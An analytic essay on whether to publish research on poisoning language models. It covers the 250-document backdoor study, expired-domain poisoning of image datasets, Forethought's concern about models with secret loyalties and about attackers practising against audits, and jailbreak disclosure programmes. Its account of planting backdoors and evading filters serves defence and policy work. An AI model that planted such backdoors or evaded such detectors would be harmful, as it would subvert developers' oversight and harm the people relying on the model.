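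The first of these points also weakens their argument. If the experiment is safe to publish because it falls short of a working attack, it is also less convincing as a warning to developers, who can reply that nobody has shown the backdoor surviving in a finished product.

Anthropic went further and argued that the results would help defenders more than attackers. It called poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because an attacker must choose the poisoned text before the developer trains the model. The developer can then examine both the data and the finished model and adapt its methods to what it finds. With ordinary software, the vendor usually releases the program first, and attackers can then study it for as long as they like.

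This assumes that the developer looks for poisoned documents and can find 250 of them in a dataset of 260 billion tokens. Souly and colleagues left the methods for doing so to future work. They also cited an attack by Bouaziz and colleagues in which a model learned responses that never appeared in its training data, so a developer can't rule out backdoors by filtering alone. Researchers have run at least one competition on the separate problem of finding a backdoor in the finished model.

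Attackers are committed to the poisoned text they have planted for only one training run. Developers collect new text for the next model, and by then an attacker who has read about a defence can write something different. Also, a company that downloads an open-weight model often has no access to its training data and can examine only the model.

Anthropic's second argument, that defenders should not be caught out by attacks they thought impossible, is more persuasive because the study contradicted a specific belief that developers might have relied on. A developer who believed that an attacker needed to poison 0.1% of the training data could reasonably have decided that nobody would go to such trouble, and spent its security budget elsewhere. It might also have tested its defences only against large amounts of poison. UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* gives a similar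 reason for publishing, which is to raise awareness and spur others to protect their models.

The argument assumes that developers will act on the correction and that defenders had more to learn from it than attackers did. Attackers can read the same papers, and any who had given up on attacking large models because of the percentage assumption now know it was wrong. Publication helps on balance only if developers can use the correction sooner or more effectively than attackers can.

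Anthropic's third argument was that attackers gain little from knowing the number, because their main difficulty is getting any text into the training data. For example, it argued, an attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could simply make that page longer. Graf and colleagues estimate that very little text planted in readers' comments would reach the final dataset, which supports the general point.

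But according to the same announcement, 250 documents are trivial to create compared with millions, which makes the vulnerability "far more accessible to potential attackers". The two statements are compatible only if they describe different attackers. A stranger who posts on the web is limited by access, whereas a contractor who writes a few hundred examples for post-training already has access and needs to know whether a few hundred are enough. The post-training experiments help answer that, so the argument is weaker when the attacker is an insider.

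### When too many people need the warning

Peter Swire, a law professor and formerly the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, tried to work out when openness helps security and when it harms it. Many programmers believe there is "no security through obscurity", while the military has traditionally held that "loose lips sink ships". In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, Swire (2004) told subscribers to the Full-Disclosure list that both sayings were often wrong.

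*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) uses the example of a pit covered by leaves to explain when secrecy protects a system. The pit works well against the first intruder on the path, but if that intruder survives, or has companions watching, later intruders will walk around it. Secrecy therefore protects a system best against a first attack, and badly when attackers can try many times, learn from each attempt and tell one another what they learned. Attackers can do all of this with popular software, because anyone can buy a copy and experiment on it at home.

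Swire developed the idea in a 2004 article, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises. He sorted disclosures into four cases by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: disclosure makes little difference | Open source: disclose |
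| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep secret | Information sharing: weigh the two effects |

He concluded that disclosure does most good when a system has many outside users, when nobody can reach only the friendly ones, and when nobody can order them to install a defence. His earlier paper gives the example of a flaw in Microsoft Outlook. If Microsoft told only its authorised representatives how to fix it, it would still have to tell thousands or even millions of people, and the secret would probably leak.

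People who build on open-weight models are in a similar position. They download a model, adapt it and put it into products, often without the original developer knowing who they are. A researcher who finds a new way to poison such models can only reach them with a public warning. But the researcher could quickly contact all of the few companies that develop frontier models, so Swire's conclusion supports a public warning mainly for the sake of people outside those companies.

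His point about repeated attacks also fits some training pipelines better than others. An attacker can practise on open models and publicly released filters, so keeping a general technique secret offers little protection there. Practising against a closed pipeline is slow because the attacker must wait for the developer to train and release a model to learn whether the poison worked. Under Swire's reasoning, a developer may therefore hide the details of its own filters. He made a similar exception for surveillance, because intruders who never see a camera don't learn how to avoid it.

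Aitel (2004), who worked at the security company Immunity, objected to Swire's comparison with physical security. He replied on the same list that people notice when someone steals a chair but may not notice when someone breaks into their computer. This objection applies especially to backdoors. In ordinary security, defenders learn a great deal from the attacks they suffer. Developers can't rely on that for backdoors and depend more on laboratory experiments, which is a further reason to publish those experiments.

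The most serious difficulty for the case is a condition that Swire himself set out. If defenders have fixed everything they can and a flaw remains, describing it helps attackers without suggesting any improvement. He cited periods in the history of cryptography when the best codebreakers could read anything the best codemakers sent. He allowed that exposing such a flaw might slightly raise the chance of a breakthrough, but would allow more attacks in the meantime. If developers can do nothing about poisoning, secrecy is better under his model. Souly and colleagues clearly thought developers could do something, since they proposed work on filtering data, detecting backdoors in trained models and removing them with further clean training.

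### Publishing a flaw that nobody can patch

Some advocates of openness think publication is useful even when no patch exists. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, argue that the vulnerability is the flaw in the system, not the particular attack a researcher has found. Hiding the attack leaves the flaw open to anyone else who discovers it. Publishing it, with some insight into how to respond, teaches other designers what to avoid.

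Their main example is anonymisation, the removal of identifying details from personal data. Organisations once published supposedly anonymous census records, viewing histories and student data. Experts had expressed doubts for years, but organisations took the risk more seriously only after researchers identified people in the published data. No technique has proved perfect since, but organisations now seem less willing to release sensitive datasets, and researchers have developed differential privacy, which mathematically limits what published results reveal about any one person.

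The example fits poisoning well because nobody could recall the data already released, just as nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model. Demonstrated attacks still changed what organisations did next. Poisoning is harder to respond to, however, because a developer that stopped using text from strangers would lose most of its training data, while an organisation worried about anonymity can decide not to publish a dataset.

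When a vendor can't patch a flaw in a model, the model's users also need to know about it. Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued that the usual disclosure rules focus too heavily on vendors. Users have to decide how much risk to accept, and may add other safeguards or use the model only for less sensitive work. They can't make these choices if only the vendor knows of the flaw.

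Lohn and Hoffman used image classifiers as an example of the problem. Small changes to a picture can fool these models. The winning entry in a competition to fix this weakness reduced accuracy from 79% to 62%, and attackers could still fool it more than half the time. They also described a bug that OpenAI found in GPT-3, one of its early language models. The company could have corrected the data and retrained the model, at an estimated cost of $4.6 million, but decided that the bug wasn't serious enough to justify it. That may have been sensible for OpenAI, but a customer with different needs might have judged it differently.

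Because retraining is so expensive, a developer has a stronger motive to dismiss a report as theoretical, which strengthens the old complaint that secrecy protects vendors from pressure. Swire made the economic version of this argument: companies with monopoly power would hide more about security than is good for society, and a software maker may ignore the benefits of openness to other people who depend on its product. *Position* (2024), a paper on the gap between AI security and established disclosure practice, cites the view that AI security is where cybersecurity was thirty years ago. At that time, in 1994, Bugtraq's subscribers were complaining about CERT.

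The 250-document study doesn't test the argument that publishing puts pressure on developers, because one of the developers with something to lose helped publish it. The argument matters more when an outsider finds a weakness that a developer would prefer to ignore.

Lohn and Hoffman recommended that researchers provide more proof-of-concept exploits for machine-learning flaws. In ordinary software, a security team can often tell whether it is exposed by checking which version it has installed. Models differ too much for this, particularly when users have adapted them, so a team may have to try the attack on its own system. Lohn and Hoffman thought providing these exploits was fairly safe, because they tended to be unreliable and researchers often assumed access that a real attacker would have to obtain.

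Their recommendation only partly suits poisoning. A team that trains or adapts models could use a published exploit to test its own pipeline on a small scale. A company that only uses a finished model would learn little from one, since it would still not know which trigger to try. Their premise that attacks are brittle also holds up less well now, because 250 documents worked consistently across model sizes and repeated runs in the 2025 study. However, Souly and colleagues still assumed that the attacker could alter a fixed number of training examples.

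### Checking the claims

Researchers can check a result only if they know how others obtained it. Souly and colleagues relied on this kind of openness when they took their main attack from Zhang and colleagues. They also relied on it for their German-switching experiments. Pythia's developers had released its code and copies of the model saved throughout training, so Souly and colleagues could repeat part of the training without the expense of a full run.

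Work by other groups has since made the claim about numbers more precise. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) examines adapters, which are small additions trained to adjust an existing model. It reports that the 7-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen 2.5 needed fewer poisoned examples than the 1.5-billion-parameter version. The evidence is thin, with three runs at each lower amount of poison and one at each higher amount, and adapters are trained at a later stage than the one at which models learn from the web text in the 2025 study. Still, the result agrees with the claim that larger models are no safer.

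Experiments by Hu and colleagues show that even far more than 250 documents may not be enough for a more complicated behaviour. If Anthropic had sent its findings only to other developers, fewer people could have discovered such limits, and the developers might have treated 250 as a general threshold. Open publication can also mislead the public, since headlines about 250 documents can reach more people than the qualifications, but others can at least correct the error publicly.

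Poisoning results are harder to check than software flaws. A programmer can often run a proof of concept in minutes, but repeating the full 2025 study would mean training dozens of models, some on 260 billion tokens. Anthropic noted that earlier experiments had been small because of the computing power required. Publication invites scrutiny, but only a few organisations can afford to repeat the largest experiments. Most outsiders can repeat only the cheaper parts or test related claims on smaller models, as the adapter experiments did.

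### Why the case is stronger for results than for code

Few advocates of openness want researchers to publish everything. Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, objected that Swire's article treated disclosure as all or nothing. Hall and colleagues say that their principles don't require releasing every detail, and they favour disclosure in stages.

Most arguments for publication apply to some levels of detail more than others. Souly and colleagues had to publish their measurements, and enough of the method to make them credible, to correct the belief that attackers need a fixed percentage of the data. A user deciding whether to trust a model needs to know what kind of attack is possible and how well it works. Neither purpose requires publishing a program that produces poisoned documents.

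Swire's interviews with security experts give a reason to leave such programs out. He learned that knowledge of attacks often spread among hackers more slowly than he had expected. Many followed scripts they did not understand and failed when one step went wrong. He described how Richard Smith, a security expert, published flaws in popular systems in general terms that professionals could follow but that gave most hackers no script to use. This protects only against unskilled attackers, since skilled ones can work from the description. It probably protects less than it did in 2001, because attackers can now ask an AI model to write the missing code.

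Researchers differ in how much they release. Souly and colleagues published their method but neither code nor data, while Hu and colleagues released their code as well. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes a backdoor in the template that formats a conversation for a model. An attacker can alter this template without touching the training data. The paper tests 18 models and describes one demonstration in enough detail for others to repeat it on a workstation, but it comes with no ready-made poisoned files for any of the models. Other researchers can still check the work, though they must do some of it themselves, and attackers have no files from the study to upload for unsuspecting users to download.

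The arguments that do call for releasing code come from people who want to test defences. Schneier's point about vendors who dismiss a flaw as theoretical applies here, although a researcher can answer a sceptical developer by sending it the code privately. Outside groups that build tools for finding backdoors have a stronger claim because they need poisoned models to test them on, though they can often make their own from a published method. If the tool looks for signs of any hidden trigger, a small model that produces gibberish may be enough for an early test, and releasing one would help an attacker very little.

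## The case for withholding methods, code or detection details

People who favour withholding want to keep back the parts an attacker could use, such as the method, the code, the poisoned data, or the workings of the filters meant to catch it. They seldom want researchers to hide an attack's existence. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) make the most developed argument for withholding in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They argue that AI researchers took their belief in openness from software security without checking whether the conditions that justify it there also hold in AI.

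### An argument borrowed from software

In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but held back the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and product reviews. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security.

Critics of OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 also drew on computer security. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, and published its code. They reasoned that malicious people could easily build their own, that defenders need to study the attack, and that "security through obscurity" does not work. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced GPT-2 and published their version to show that holding it back was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often delay publication by only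 about a month, while OpenAI had waited several.

Shevlane and Dafoe answer that openness works in software because of particular facts about software. They turn those facts into questions researchers can ask in any field.

| Question | Their answer for software vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Would attackers get the knowledge anyway? | Probably, because flaws are plentiful and easier to find than new scientific results |
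| Can attackers use it? | Often with little skill, if someone supplies the exploit |
| Do defenders need it? | Yes, because it helps them write a patch |
| Does a good defence exist? | Usually, because someone can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely |
| How hard is it to spread the defence? | Fairly easy, because automatic updates deliver it and a website's owner can apply it at once |

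These answers describe the best case for software. In 2001, Scott Culp complained that users had ignored some patches for a year. If disclosure has served software reasonably well despite such delays, it may work under worse conditions than Shevlane and Dafoe suppose.

Most of Shevlane and Dafoe's AI examples also concern people who use AI to deceive others, which is a different problem from poisoning. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. They exploited people's trust in familiar voices, which nobody can patch, whereas the company that trained a poisoned model can change it, although at great expense. Because of this difference, their general conclusion, which they call tentative, that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases doesn't transfer directly to poisoning, though the questions they ask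 are still useful here.

### What attackers would gain

Whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway depends on how detailed it is. Anyone can guess that planted text might influence a model. Finding out how many documents it takes is much harder, and Souly and colleagues trained 72 models to do it. An intelligence agency could repeat that work, but most criminals could not. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers. Secrecy may hinder many weaker groups even if it does nothing to stop a state. Shevlane and Dafoe add that attackers can learn from one another, so a single independent discovery may spread. Researchers have measured how often outsiders rediscover a flaw, but mainly in software.

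A paper helps an attacker only if they can use it. For poisoning, the main obstacle, as Anthropic points out, is access to the training data. That doesn't stop an insider, or someone who plans to upload an altered open-weight model under a familiar name.

Shevlane and Dafoe combine the two questions in what they call the "Goldilocks zone". Publication most helps people in this zone, who can apply a method but would not have thought of it. It does little for people who cannot apply the method or who are skilled enough to have invented it.

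Each part of a publication helps a different group of attackers. A new insight can help even very skilled attackers if they would not have reached it themselves. Code helps less skilled attackers, since experts can rebuild it from the paper. A trained model helps people who cannot afford to train one. In poisoning research, releasing a model with a harmful backdoor would help the widest range of attackers, because they would only have to persuade someone to download it. Publishing the number of documents needed to plant the backdoor helps a narrower group, mainly people who have access to training data and some idea of what to write.

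Withholding code protects less than it did in 2020, because AI coding assistants can now supply the missing code. To get the same protection, researchers would have to withhold the method too, and other scientists would lose much more from that. The assistants may also help attackers devise their own methods, in which case withholding either one would protect less.

### Practising against the filter

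Research on defence can also help attackers, because someone who knows how a detector works can look for ways round it. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of Grover, a model that generates news articles, whose developers also built a detector for its articles. When they used the detector to discard the articles it recognised, it had more trouble with those that remained. An attacker with a copy of the detector could filter articles in the same way and publish only those it missed. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason not to make detectors freely available.

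*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, applies similar reasoning to training pipelines. It is concerned with "secret loyalties", in which a model covertly advances a particular person's interests, either all the time or only after a trigger. The attacker might be an employee, a foreign government or an AI system with aims of its own. According to the note, such attacks could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research.

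The note proposes experiments in which one team poisons a model and another tries to detect the poisoning. The defenders first commit to a set of data filters and audits, which are tests of the finished model. The attackers then get increasing advantages until they succeed, including repeated attempts against those defences. If repeated attempts help attackers substantially, Forethought suggests that developers may need to restrict information about their audits and filters.

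Both suggestions are conditional, and the note, which is rough by its own description, reports no experiments. It lists whether an attacker who knows the audits can reliably evade them among the questions for researchers to answer. The Grover results support the general mechanism, but they also suggest another remedy, since the detector performed better after its developers trained it on many of the articles it had missed. A developer that keeps updating its filters may depend less on keeping them secret.

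Secrecy would also have to extend inside the company. If the attacker may be an employee, hiding a filter from the public achieves little while every engineer can run it. Outsiders also cannot look for flaws in a filter they have never seen, so a weak one may stay weak for years. A developer could reduce this problem by keeping only its own settings and combination of tests private, while researchers continue to publish the general methods. Attackers could still practise against the published methods, but they would not know whether an attack that beat them would also work on the real pipeline.

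### A rule for the whole field

Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers deciding whether to publish a risky paper to ask which decision they would like the whole field to adopt. They would exclude the common arguments that someone else would soon publish the same thing or that the paper adds little to what is already in print. Researchers can make these arguments about almost any paper, so a field that accepts them will end up publishing everything.

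That rule weakens one reason Souly and colleagues gave for publishing the 250-document study, which was that Zhang and colleagues had already published the attack it used. Another was that the study had not shown a backdoor surviving realistic post-training, but Shevlane and Dafoe recommend judging a line of research by what it is likely to lead to, since later work may remove the shortcomings that make a paper seem safe. Some people had thought GPT-2 harmless because its text was hard to steer, but later models, including Grover, soon began to overcome that limitation. In poisoning research, Hu and colleagues reported in 2026 that backdoors planted in pretraining could survive post-training. Souly and colleagues' decision to release neither code nor data is easier to defend, because other researchers could do the same without losing the main result.

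Nobody can impose the rule, because poisoning research comes from companies, universities and government institutes in several countries, which have no common policy on publication. If one researcher withholds a method and three other groups publish it, attackers still get the method, and the researcher has only delayed a warning to defenders.

The rule sometimes favours publication. If everyone who measured poisoning had kept the results private, developers might still rely on the fixed-percentage assumption.

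### What defenders would gain

A publication can help defenders by suggesting a solution or alerting them to a problem, but only if they would not have discovered it on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that the defenders in AI are sometimes large technology companies, which employ many researchers and are the most likely to make the discovery themselves. This was partly true of the 250-document study, which Anthropic helped carry out. Small developers and companies that adapt open-weight models are less likely to make such discoveries.

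Publication is most useful as an alert when it reveals one of a system's many hidden weaknesses, and adds little when everyone already knows the one obvious way to misuse a technology. Developers have known for years that poisoning is possible, so the 250-document study was useful as an alert mainly because it reported how many documents an attack could require.

Publication also helps if it brings more people to work on a solution and if what they learn about the attack is useful for defence. Shevlane and Dafoe give nuclear engineering as an extreme case where such knowledge is not useful, because a centrifuge design does not help anyone build a better bunker. Knowledge of poisoning attacks is more useful to defenders, since a developer who knows how an attack works can make examples of it and test its filters on them. This is a stronger reason to give the method to people who run filters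 than to give it to everyone.

The case for withholding is strongest on the two remaining questions, whether a good defence exists and how hard that defence is to distribute. On the first, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a weakness is fundamental to a system or a small change could remove it. Current defences against poisoning reduce the risk without removing it, and developers cannot deliver them to existing copies of open-weight models.

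Shevlane and Dafoe are wary of arguments, like Lohn and Hoffman's, for letting users decide how much risk to take. They write that such language sounds empowering but may leave people with a problem that has no good solution. This objection applies only partly here, since users can still keep a suspect model away from sensitive work.

Together, the answers support publishing measured results and withholding finished poisoned data. The case for publishing the method is weaker than for the results but stronger than for the poisoned data. These answers cover only security. Shevlane and Dafoe set aside the other benefits of open research, such as scientific progress and economic growth, but say a publication policy should weigh those too.

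### Locks and influenza

Researchers in other fields have had to decide whether to publish flaws that nobody could cheaply fix. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist then at AT&T Labs, published an attack on the mechanical locks used in many offices, hotels and apartment buildings where one master key opens every door. He showed that a person with an ordinary key to one door could work out the master key. He wrote that there was "no simple or completely effective countermeasure" short of giving up master keys. As Shevlane and Dafoe note, that would have meant replacing locks by hand around the world.

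Blaze published enough detail for readers to repeat the attack, and locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe see a clash of cultures, in which a researcher trained in computer security applied that field's habits to locks, which do not update themselves. But some locksmiths told Blaze that they had known of the method for years. They had not told building owners, who might have chosen different locks for sensitive rooms, yet some people with a reason to misuse the method had learned it anyway.

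Authorities did try to withhold the details of some influenza research. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* on viruses they had made based on H5N1 bird flu. The viruses could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely infected humans, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it.

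In December 2011 a board that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. The journals held the papers back while officials looked for a way to give the details to scientists and health agencies that needed them, but the officials found no workable way. A meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012 favoured full publication after a delay. In March the board reviewed revised versions and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared in full by the end of June. Flu researchers had meanwhile agreed to a pause in such experiments, which lasted about a year.

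The board had asked the journals to withhold the details from the public and share them with the right people, but no list of those people existed, and there was no legal way to share the details only with them. The details were also useful for defense, because laboratories that monitor bird flu could look for the same mutations in wild viruses. A researcher with a new poisoning method would have the same problem sharing it selectively with people who adapt open-weight models, though not with the few developers of frontier models.

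### Weaknesses in cryptography, 2026

Two AI companies have withheld a discovery of their own. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand attack by quantum computers.

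OpenAI and Anthropic withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that neither the companies nor the US government named the affected standards or said whether the weaknesses break them or only reduce their security. The government did receive reports, as did at least one other company, Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Cloudflare's chief executive confirming the briefing. The public and most outside cryptographers learned nothing for months. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies had been in private talks with the government since the summer.

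On 2 December the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies also called for a faster move. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

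This is close to what Culp meant by his aspirin analogy. The authorities could tell people what to do without explaining the attack because a replacement based on different mathematics already existed. Poisoning has no such replacement, so a developer who heard only that a secret technique worked better than expected would not know what to change.

The secrecy caused problems even though a replacement was available. Johnson describes an "information vacuum" that people filled with rumours, including fears that banks would be exposed within days or weeks. Experts had to work from hints. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the agency's wording that a widely used family of codes, 256-bit elliptic curves, was probably broken or much weaker than thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, drew less confident conclusions from the same list of algorithms,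 because earlier NSA guidance had already recommended the alternatives the agency now favoured. He added that people could act without settling the question.

Attackers can use hints too. Valsorda also concluded that the attack probably runs on ordinary computers, which would help anyone deciding whether to look for it. An announcement about poisoning might start the same kind of search, for example if it said that a small change makes backdoors much harder to remove.

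Anthropic published some of what its models found. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected a system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at such work, because cryptographers were still choosing the new standards and could gain confidence in those that survived. On 30 November, days before the joint statement, Anthropic published further attacks on the mathematics behind some post-quantum schemes. These attacks would need an impossibly powerful quantum computer to threaten deployed systems.

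The company seems to have published what was theoretical and withheld what endangered systems in use. That line is harder to draw in poisoning research. An experiment on a small model endangers no existing product, but if the method also works on larger models, it may endanger the next model a developer trains on web text.

### Goldwasser's reply and the cost to outsiders

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, replied to the calls for restriction the day before the joint statement. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders or a handful of AI laboratories. In her view, cryptography is strong because people have attacked it openly for decades. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products,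 so she has a commercial interest in confidence in the field, but the facts support her, since two competing companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other.

She argues mainly against slowing research. She supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use and defenders need time to respond, and Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in the statement in which they declined to publish their methods. If she is right that others will make the same discoveries, withholding can only give defenders more time. That time was useful in cryptography because people could use it to move to new standards. In poisoning, its usefulness depends on what developers can do with it, such as closing a route into their data or filtering the next training set.

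The withheld material also needs protection. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work. A developer that keeps a poisoning method unpublished must also trust its own staff, because those with access to training data are among the people best placed to use it.

The US government may now restrict some AI research as well as withhold results. Anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (*NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, The Jerusalem Post). The agency was also reportedly considering measures that would require security clearances for sensitive work in the AI industry, let it see significant findings first, and limit how commercial users could use AI to find weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements.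 The US government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science, and its attempt to control encryption software in the 1990s failed.

Similar rules for poisoning would most restrict researchers outside the large companies. Many could not get an American clearance, and if commercial models refused to help with attacks, these researchers would lose a tool for testing defences. Developers would still have their own unrestricted models and unpublished results. Shevlane and Dafoe, who make the case for caution, acknowledge that open publication lets outsiders see some of what AI companies are working on, and that without it outsiders would find it harder to hold the companies to account for the safety of that work.

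## The case for telling the affected parties first

Coordinated disclosure starts with warning the people who can fix a flaw, but in poisoning research it is often unclear who those people are or what they could fix. In one well-documented case, however, researchers found the same flaw in ten datasets, warned the maintainers of all ten and supplied a fix.

### Ten datasets and a missing check

Many image datasets are just lists of web addresses with a caption for each picture, because storing and redistributing the pictures themselves would cost too much or raise privacy and copyright problems. People training a model on such a dataset download the pictures from the original sites, sometimes years after the maintainers compiled the list.

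LAION-400M and COYO-700M each list the web addresses of hundreds of millions of images. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that hardly anyone checked whether an address still led to the image the maintainers had seen. Some domains had expired, so a stranger could buy them and supply different images. The researchers estimated that an outsider could have controlled 0.01% of either dataset for about $60. Earlier poisoning attacks had often needed no more than that share of the data.

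The researchers tested this by replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in a private copy of LAION-400M. A model trained on that copy mislabelled the targeted picture in 60% of cases. Such a model always gives the same picture the same label, so the figure does not depend on repeated attempts.

The researchers bought a few of the lapsed addresses and counted the requests that arrived. They served no pictures from the addresses, so they did not poison any public dataset. Over six months they recorded more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also checked two of the datasets for signs that someone had already used the flaw, and found none.

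The researchers recommended that maintainers publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. The downloading program can then discard any picture whose fingerprint does not match. Six of the ten datasets adopted hashes. The researchers also added the check as an option in img2dataset, the program behind about three-quarters of the requests they had logged, so users would not have to write their own.

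The response on six of the ten datasets came from only two organizations. Four of the six belong to LAION, a German non-profit, and the other two to Google, where several of the researchers worked. Two of the remaining four had published hashes before the study, but most downloading programs ignored them. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. Their makers could not have been warned privately in advance, and the paper evidently did not persuade them to add hashes.

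Carlini and colleagues also told Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, that malicious edits could persist in its snapshots. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the problem before the paper came out. One proposed remedy was to hold each snapshot back for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Editors of the English Wikipedia reverse about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the number that get through to about a fifth of the current number. Carlini and colleagues do not report that Wikipedia adopted the proposal.

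### Why hashes worked, and what they cannot do

The flaw in the image datasets lay in how people distributed the data. The maintainers knew which pictures they had originally collected, so a program could compare each download with the original without having to recognise poisoned pictures or predict what a model would learn from them. The maintainers were also easy to identify, and most users downloaded the data with the same tool, so that tool could deliver the fix to them. Coordinated disclosure in ordinary software relies on the same conditions.

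Even this fix would discard many usable pictures. When the researchers compared a 2018 download of one dataset with a fresh one, 2.9 million of its 3.3 million pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so strict checking would discard about 60% of the pictures still available. Websites routinely resize or re-encode pictures, which changes the hash without changing what anyone sees. A looser fingerprint that tolerates small changes would keep more of these pictures, but an attacker could design a picture to fool it.

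A hash also shows only that a picture has not changed since the maintainers first visited the site. Poison that was already there would pass the check, and the check would not repair a model already trained on an altered download.

The 250-document result of Souly and colleagues concerns how models learn, so comparing files cannot fix the problem. A page written to poison a model has no clean original. Carlini and colleagues say much the same of Common Crawl, which has no trusted snapshot to compare against and no curator who could spot malicious changes. Ordinary pages may also change completely between visits. Developers could accept only material that appears on many separate sites, which would force an attacker to poison more of them, but Carlini and colleagues leave the details of such a defence to later work.

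Telling the affected parties first suits a researcher who has found a particular route into training data, because someone usually controls that route. A private warning is much less useful when the finding is that a backdoor needs less poisoned data than people thought, because the recipients can examine their data more closely but have no specific fix to install.

### Whom to tell when everyone trains on the web

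No single party owns a flaw in how models learn from web text. *Position* lists the question of who owns a vulnerability among the unresolved problems of AI security, and argues that attempts to adapt existing reporting processes are "doomed to fail". The dataset case suggests that this is too pessimistic when a flaw has an owner.

A researcher could write to each frontier developer separately, but developers' own rules can make this difficult. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe the difficulties of reporting jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that produce help with weapons of mass destruction, but participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. It is unclear whether a participant who has signed may tell a second developer that the same jailbreak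 works on its model. Anthropic's newer programme for hacking-related jailbreaks has no such agreement and expressly lets researchers warn other companies.

Researchers outside these programmes may get no answer. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper told SpaceXAI (then xAI) about a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon. The report went to the address the company gives for such reports and received only an automated reply. If a company can overlook a report that serious about its own product, it may also overlook a general warning about training data.

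Several groups have proposed ways to organise reporting. In 2024, Cattell and colleagues suggested "coordinated flaw disclosure", in which a developer publishes a model card, a document stating the model's purpose and known weaknesses. Anyone who finds behaviour that contradicts the card can submit examples. If the developer rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at confidential data the developer does not want to show the finder.

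In *From bugs to bypasses* (September 2025), AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considered how far software practice could help with jailbreaks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they wanted each reporting programme to have a clear scope and to make reports easy to track and reproduce. Rowe notes in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that they also advised developers to establish sound security management before inviting reports, since developers might otherwise mishandle them.

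In 2025, Longpre and others proposed a approach to third-party flaw reporting that defined flaws broadly to include safety problems as well as security ones. FLARE-AI, a reporting form that Longpre and colleagues released in 2026, is similarly broad. It has six required fields and can send one report to dozens of developers, agencies and databases. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would go further and set up an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade their severity and manage their release.

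| Proposal | Several recipients | Deadline | Flaws without a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated flaw disclosure, 2024 | Each report goes to one developer, with appeal to a panel | No general rule, but gives a 90-day wait as an example | The developer may declare them out of scope |
| AISI and NCSC principles, 2025 | How to handle attacks that work on several models is an open question | How public programmes should be is an open question | How to mitigate weaknesses is an open question |
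| FLARE-AI, 2026 | The finder chooses them on a single form | Left to those involved and to policymakers | Accepts reports of them |
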